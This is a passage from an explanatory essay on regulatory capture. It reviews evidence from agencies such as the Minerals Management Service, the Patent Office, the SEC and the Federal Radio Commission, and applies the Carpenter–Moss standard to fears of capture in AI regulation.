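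The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil drilling, looked like a much clearer case. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico, commentators on all sides called the agency captured. Some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts from oil companies. In a chapter of the volume, Christopher Carrigan accepts that this happened but argues that it does not explain the agency's preference for drilling. Congress had given the agency aims that could conflict, and much of the public supported producing more energy. The agency was largely doing what voters and legislators wanted when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been off limits.

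Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer reach a similar conclusion about mine safety. Critics of the Mine Safety and Health Administration see a cycle in which it neglects safety until a disaster, gets tough for a while, and then gives in to the industry again. Gordon and Hafer found that, besides the industry's influence, enforcement depended on who the agency's political appointees were and how much attention the public paid to mine safety. On their account, the agency goes easier on mine owners when voters have elected a government that favors business.

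Both studies trace the agencies' leniency partly to elected politicians but leave open why the politicians wanted it. Oil and mining companies may have influenced them. That could still be capture, since Stigler's theory was about parties and legislatures, and Carpenter and Moss's definition includes laws as well as how agencies apply them. Carrigan's evidence of public support makes industry influence less likely to be the full explanation for drilling, but neither study rules it out.

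### Regulators who want another job

Studies of individual officials can come closer to identifying the cause. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matches about one million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office with the examiners who decided them, and identifies which examiners later went to work for law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications roughly at random within small technical groups, so examiners could not simply choose the best applications from firms they liked.

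Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's overall generosity and each firm's overall success rate. That is a difference of about 8.5 percentage points, at a patent office that granted 63 percent of all applications.

Several further results make it less likely that examiners joined firms because they had come to admire their good applications. These examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. The favoritism was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners. Examiners who later left the patent office were more generous to firms near the universities they had attended, while those who stayed were not. Patents that examiners granted to their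 future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job affects decisions and makes them worse. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the law firms may have done nothing except hire people. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their results do not imply an explicit agreement, and that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

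Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, looked for the same motive in the records of 22 million federal employees. Senior officials may not contact their former agency about its business for a year after leaving, but the restriction applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. At 33 agencies, unusually many people earned just less than the threshold, apparently turning down raises and promotions to stay below it.

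Kalmenovitz and colleagues' best test comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Its staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, and the clustering began only in 2014. SEC attorneys above the threshold, whose outside prospects had just worsened, then increased their enforcement. The researchers also found that agencies with clustering impose fewer rules and less paperwork, but this is weaker evidence because those agencies differ from others in many ways.

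Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture, and that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. An official can impress a future employer by being tough and skillful as well as by being lenient, and which works better may depend on the job.

One can therefore learn little about capture by counting former officials in industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports on a study of 6,430 directors and executives at America's largest listed companies. Only 495 had come from government, and only 128 of those had stayed in the same sector. Few or none had come from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Aviation Administration. But the count leaves out anyone who took a less senior job or joined a law firm, as the patent examiners did.

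### Is the standard too strict?

Wallach objects that Carpenter and Moss's definition is so demanding that probably no case can satisfy it without controversy, as they more or less admit in a footnote about the Civil Aeronautics Board. They reply that they would rather miss some cases, because false diagnoses are currently far more common. A researcher who can prove only part of a claim can still report that part, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did. This is a reasonable defense of the standard, but it weakens Moss and Carpenter's case for suspecting that strong capture is rare, which rests partly on the difficulty of finding credible evidence of it. If the standard misses real cases, the small number of proven cases is poor evidence that strong capture is rare.

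Wallach also complains that some of the volume's contributors do not follow the standard. Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture at the Department of Transportation because the industry was heavily involved in writing rules and consistently influenced them. She gave no account of the public interest, so she could not distinguish capture from businesses winning arguments on the merits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar praised the FDA for overcoming the tobacco industry's resistance to regulation. Wallach points out that Philip Morris lobbied for FDA regulation in the 2000s, and may well have wanted it as protection from new competitors.

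He suspects that the word "capture" is attractive mainly because it is useful for attacking opponents. In the 1970s it helped the case for deregulation, and he thinks Carpenter and Moss now want it to help the case for more regulation. In either case, a critic who calls an agency captured can accuse opponents of bad faith without showing that the policy is bad. Carpenter and Moss's standard at least partly answers this objection, since it requires the critic to say what the public interest is and defend that view.

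Richard Posner, in his chapter, suggests retiring the term "capture." It suited agencies that each regulated a single industry and sometimes ran it like a cartel. Since the 1970s, much regulation has come from agencies that deal with one subject, such as pollution or product safety, across many industries. Companies mostly want these agencies to demand less of them, rather than to take them over. Moss and Carpenter agree with Posner about the change but prefer to widen the definition, which has the advantage of applying the same standard of proof to attempts to weaken rules as to attempts to obtain them. The older kind of capture has not disappeared, and Carpenter allows that occupational licensing may still be a good example.

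Carpenter has since come closer to Posner's view. In his essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, he writes that "capture" has become "too sexy for its own (or our) good." People use it for so many mechanisms that it has lost much of its meaning, and often when they are merely disappointed with a policy. He still thinks the influence it describes is important, and would like researchers to stop relying on the word and study how industries weaken regulation. They would still have to show what the industry did and what the agency would have done otherwise.

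## What does this imply for regulators of new technologies?

An agency in charge of a new technology must make decisions before anyone knows how the technology will develop, and the established firms usually know the most about it. Radio was an early example. Regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. In 1926 a court ruling and an opinion from the acting attorney general took away the government's power to assign frequencies, and stations began to interfere with each other's signals. Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in February 1927 to restore order. The commission could have made room by opening more of the spectrum to broadcasting, but on April 5 it declined, citing the "manifest inconvenience to the listening public."

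Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argued that this decision protected the big stations. Broadcasters had voted down a proposal to extend the band at an industry conference in 1925, and a trade magazine wanted about 400 stations closed instead. The official objection to extending the band was that listeners would have to buy new radios. Hazlett replied that people with old sets could have gone on using the old band, with less interference. They could not have heard the stations on the new frequencies, but they would also have lost those stations if the commission had closed them. Under the commission, the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. Hazlett did not think that broadcasters got everything they wanted, since politicians gained influence over programming, so his account is closer to Peltzman's model of shared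 gains than to Stigler's.

David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the case in *Capturing History* (2014). According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, there is no evidence that broadcasters tried to influence the decision improperly, and they hardly needed to, because every major interest group supported it. According to ProMarket, manufacturers feared that stations on new frequencies would make their receivers obsolete. Moss and Decker also warn that it is circular for a historian to use Stigler's theory to infer that broadcasters were behind the decision and then count the decision as evidence for the theory.

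The agreement was not quite complete. Hazlett mentions an Indiana listeners' association that wanted engineers to study higher frequencies, and a complaint in a 1927 article about "selfish set manufacturers," which suggests that some manufacturers hoped to sell new radios. But the 1925 vote shows only what broadcasters wanted. In a 2014 article, Hazlett added that Congress reenacted the radio law in 1934, which he took as evidence that it had intended the law's results. Congress may have intended them, but that doesn't show who persuaded it.

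In 1927, stations that did not exist yet had nobody to speak for them. The Federal Radio Commission could have shut them out just by listening to the people who already had a stake in radio. The same can happen with any new technology, whether or not the industry has captured the agency.

### When firms know more than the agency

Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models industries that outsiders find very hard to understand. In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. Even an honest agency therefore depends heavily on the firm.

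Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public gains nothing if a product is banned, loses 20 if it is left unregulated, and gains 50 under ideal rules. An honest agency that relies on the firm's information might achieve a gain of 30. That is the best it could do with what it knew, and replacing its officials would change nothing unless the new ones knew more. An observer might still suspect capture, because the firm does better than it would under ideal rules. Moss and Carpenter note that complexity does not always have this effect. In the United States, for example, companies have to produce evidence about a drug before they can sell it.

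AI companies have a similar advantage in knowledge. A company might let an outside evaluator study its internal data on how quickly its models are improving, but keep the most informative evidence out of the published report so that competitors cannot use it. The evaluator is not a regulator and could not order the company to publish anything. Even if the company's reason was good, others, including government officials, would have to take much of the evaluator's estimate on trust. An agency with a legal right to see the evidence would be better off, though it would still depend on records the company produced.

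In cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's views and serve the industry in good faith. Kwak (2014) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators pick up beliefs from the people around them as well as from evidence. Before the financial crisis, the SEC let the major investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital. In return it got new oversight powers, which it barely used. Kwak thinks federal regulators had largely come to believe that deregulation was good for the public.

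Cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak accepts that there were plausible arguments for deregulation at the time, so regulators may have believed in it without social pressure. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he also concedes that regulatory decisions have too many causes to isolate this one, and that data on regulators' social ties are hard to find. It still matters in practice whether officials know too little, which is McCarty's problem, or have absorbed the industry's outlook. Better data would help in the first case, but in the second, officials might interpret the data as the industry does.

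### Would AI rules keep out small developers?

People who worry about capture in AI policy have two opposite fears. One is that licensing or approval rules will shut out small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. The other is that companies will weaken or delay rules, or get the federal government to override state laws.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for the first fear. He cites Thomas Metcalf, who argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, its resources are concentrated, and companies know more than regulators. Dickinson adds that dominant companies promote standards based on their own practices, which competitors may struggle to meet.

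His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A real-estate developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law to head it off. They took some of the language from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the law had vague definitions and exceptions that favored the industry. Small firms also faced proportionally higher compliance costs.

This evidence only weakly supports the fear. The lobbying mostly softened the law, so if this was capture, it was corrosive capture. Any rule with a fixed cost is relatively more expensive for small firms, so their higher relative costs do not show that large firms wanted that effect. Dickinson also accepts that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. He would rather have courts apply existing law on fraud and other harms to new technologies. But by his own account the big companies are also well equipped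 to fight in court, so this would not remove their advantage.

The danger to small developers depends on what the rules require. Two of the first binding laws on the most capable AI models are the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Both require developers of the most powerful models to address serious risks and report serious incidents, but neither, as enacted, requires an agency's approval before a model is released. The European law exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

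Approval regulation, under which a product may not be sold until an agency has approved it, would be a bigger obstacle. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell identified several problems with it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The product is hard to define, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms, and many companies may be involved in building and using one model. They thought better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help, and the European and Californian laws have since begun to provide some of that experience. An approval agency might still favor familiar developers, even without capture, as in Carpenter's model of drug review.

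In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on the social network X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires three things of such an accusation:

- **An account of the public interest.** Sacks gave a partial one, that state rules harm start-ups. Others could test this claim, but his post did not establish it.
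- **A shift in policy toward the industry's interest.** This is not shown. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but that law puts the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals. An entry barrier would put them on newcomers.
- **Intent and action by the industry.** The action is partly shown, because Anthropic publicly supported the bill. But it did so only days before the legislature passed it, which is poor evidence that it caused the result. Nobody has shown that it meant to hurt smaller competitors. A company can also believe in a rule and profit from it, playing both of Yandle's parts, the Baptist and the bootlegger.

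### Are companies weakening the rules?

The second fear applies even if no licensing system is ever created. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use technical claims about AI safety to steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor them. A March 2025 letter from OpenAI supports both fears. In it, the company recommended that the federal government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that publishes its models openly, and proposed relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government.

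That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Some companies had wanted this, but the administration had its own reasons for opposing state regulation, so the order alone does not show that the companies caused it.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, ten their influence over academics, and nine their control of information. These are informed opinions and do not measure how much influence companies have.

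*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) has since measured one possible channel, using public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. From 13,698 comments, the researchers removed near-duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 and compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

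Civil society groups, universities, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, though one might expect businesses to cite the most if they were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. About 42 percent of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet gone through peer review, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than businesses did. More than half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations.

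Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. This limited conclusion seems right, but citations are a poor measure of the advantage that McCarty describes, because a company that tells an agency how its own model behaves may have nobody to cite. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may reach agencies through them. Companies also have other channels, such as lobbying and congressional testimony.

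The data do not fully support describing civil society groups as "honest brokers". These groups cited many kinds of sources, but the study did not examine how they used them, and a group can cite a wide range of sources to support one side. The study also could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation.

### What might prevent capture

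Carpenter and Moss's volume suggests many ways to limit capture, but there is little evidence for most of them. In-house expertise directly addresses McCarty's problem. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found that the health agencies had built up scientific expertise and were more independent of industry. This is encouraging, but with so few agencies one cannot separate the effect of expertise from other differences between food companies and gun dealers. McCarty recommends making regulators' careers less dependent on the industry. That would be difficult in AI. Dickinson notes that a federal audit office found a severe shortage of AI specialists in government and pay too low to attract them.

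Outside experts could fill some of the gap. Kwak suggests academic advisory boards, and Susan Webb Yackee found state and local officials a useful counterweight to business in transport rulemaking. But academics may depend on the industry too. Luigi Zingales raised this concern about economists, and AI companies fund academic research and control much of the computing power and data it needs. Kwak also proposes appointing devil's advocates inside agencies. This might help with cultural capture, but Moss and Carpenter cite no test of it.

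The evidence on public comment is mixed. Steven Croley's case studies suggest that open procedures help weaker groups keep up with what agencies are doing. But Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. In 2003 a federal banking regulator received more than 2,700 letters about its plan to override state laws. Kwak reports that, excluding form letters, most of them opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it.

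Press scrutiny has somewhat better support, mostly from studies of legislatures. Alexander Dyck, Moss and Zingales found that lawmakers in the Progressive Era were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after investigative journalists had covered an issue. After news of contamination at Love Canal, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 over the chemical industry's fierce objections. But press attention often comes only after a disaster.

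Courts can strike down a badly reasoned decision, and judges with lifetime tenure are harder to influence than regulators. But someone with legal standing has to sue, usually after the rule is in place, and courts may side with the agency. While a California woman was suing Citibank over late fees, the bank's regulator proposed a rule that took such fees out of California's control, and in 1996 the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. In 2024 the Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws. This makes it easier to challenge rules that favor an industry, as well as rules that restrain it.

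None of this helps much when an agency fails to act, which is a common form of corrosive capture. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews proposed rules, to review inaction more thoroughly. They argue that the office is hard to capture because it deals with many industries. That is plausible, but their proposal is largely untested.

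Stricter separation from industry also has a drawback. Tai (2019) points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that companies pay to produce useful information partly because they hope to influence policy with it. If an agency shuts them out, it may lose that information.

Splitting authority among several agencies has a similar drawback. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in a model that dividing information among regulators can make it harder for any one of them to collude with a company. McCarty doubts this remedy because the problem in a complex industry may be that regulators know too little, rather than that they collude. Dividing a few experts among several agencies would then leave each agency more dependent on the companies.
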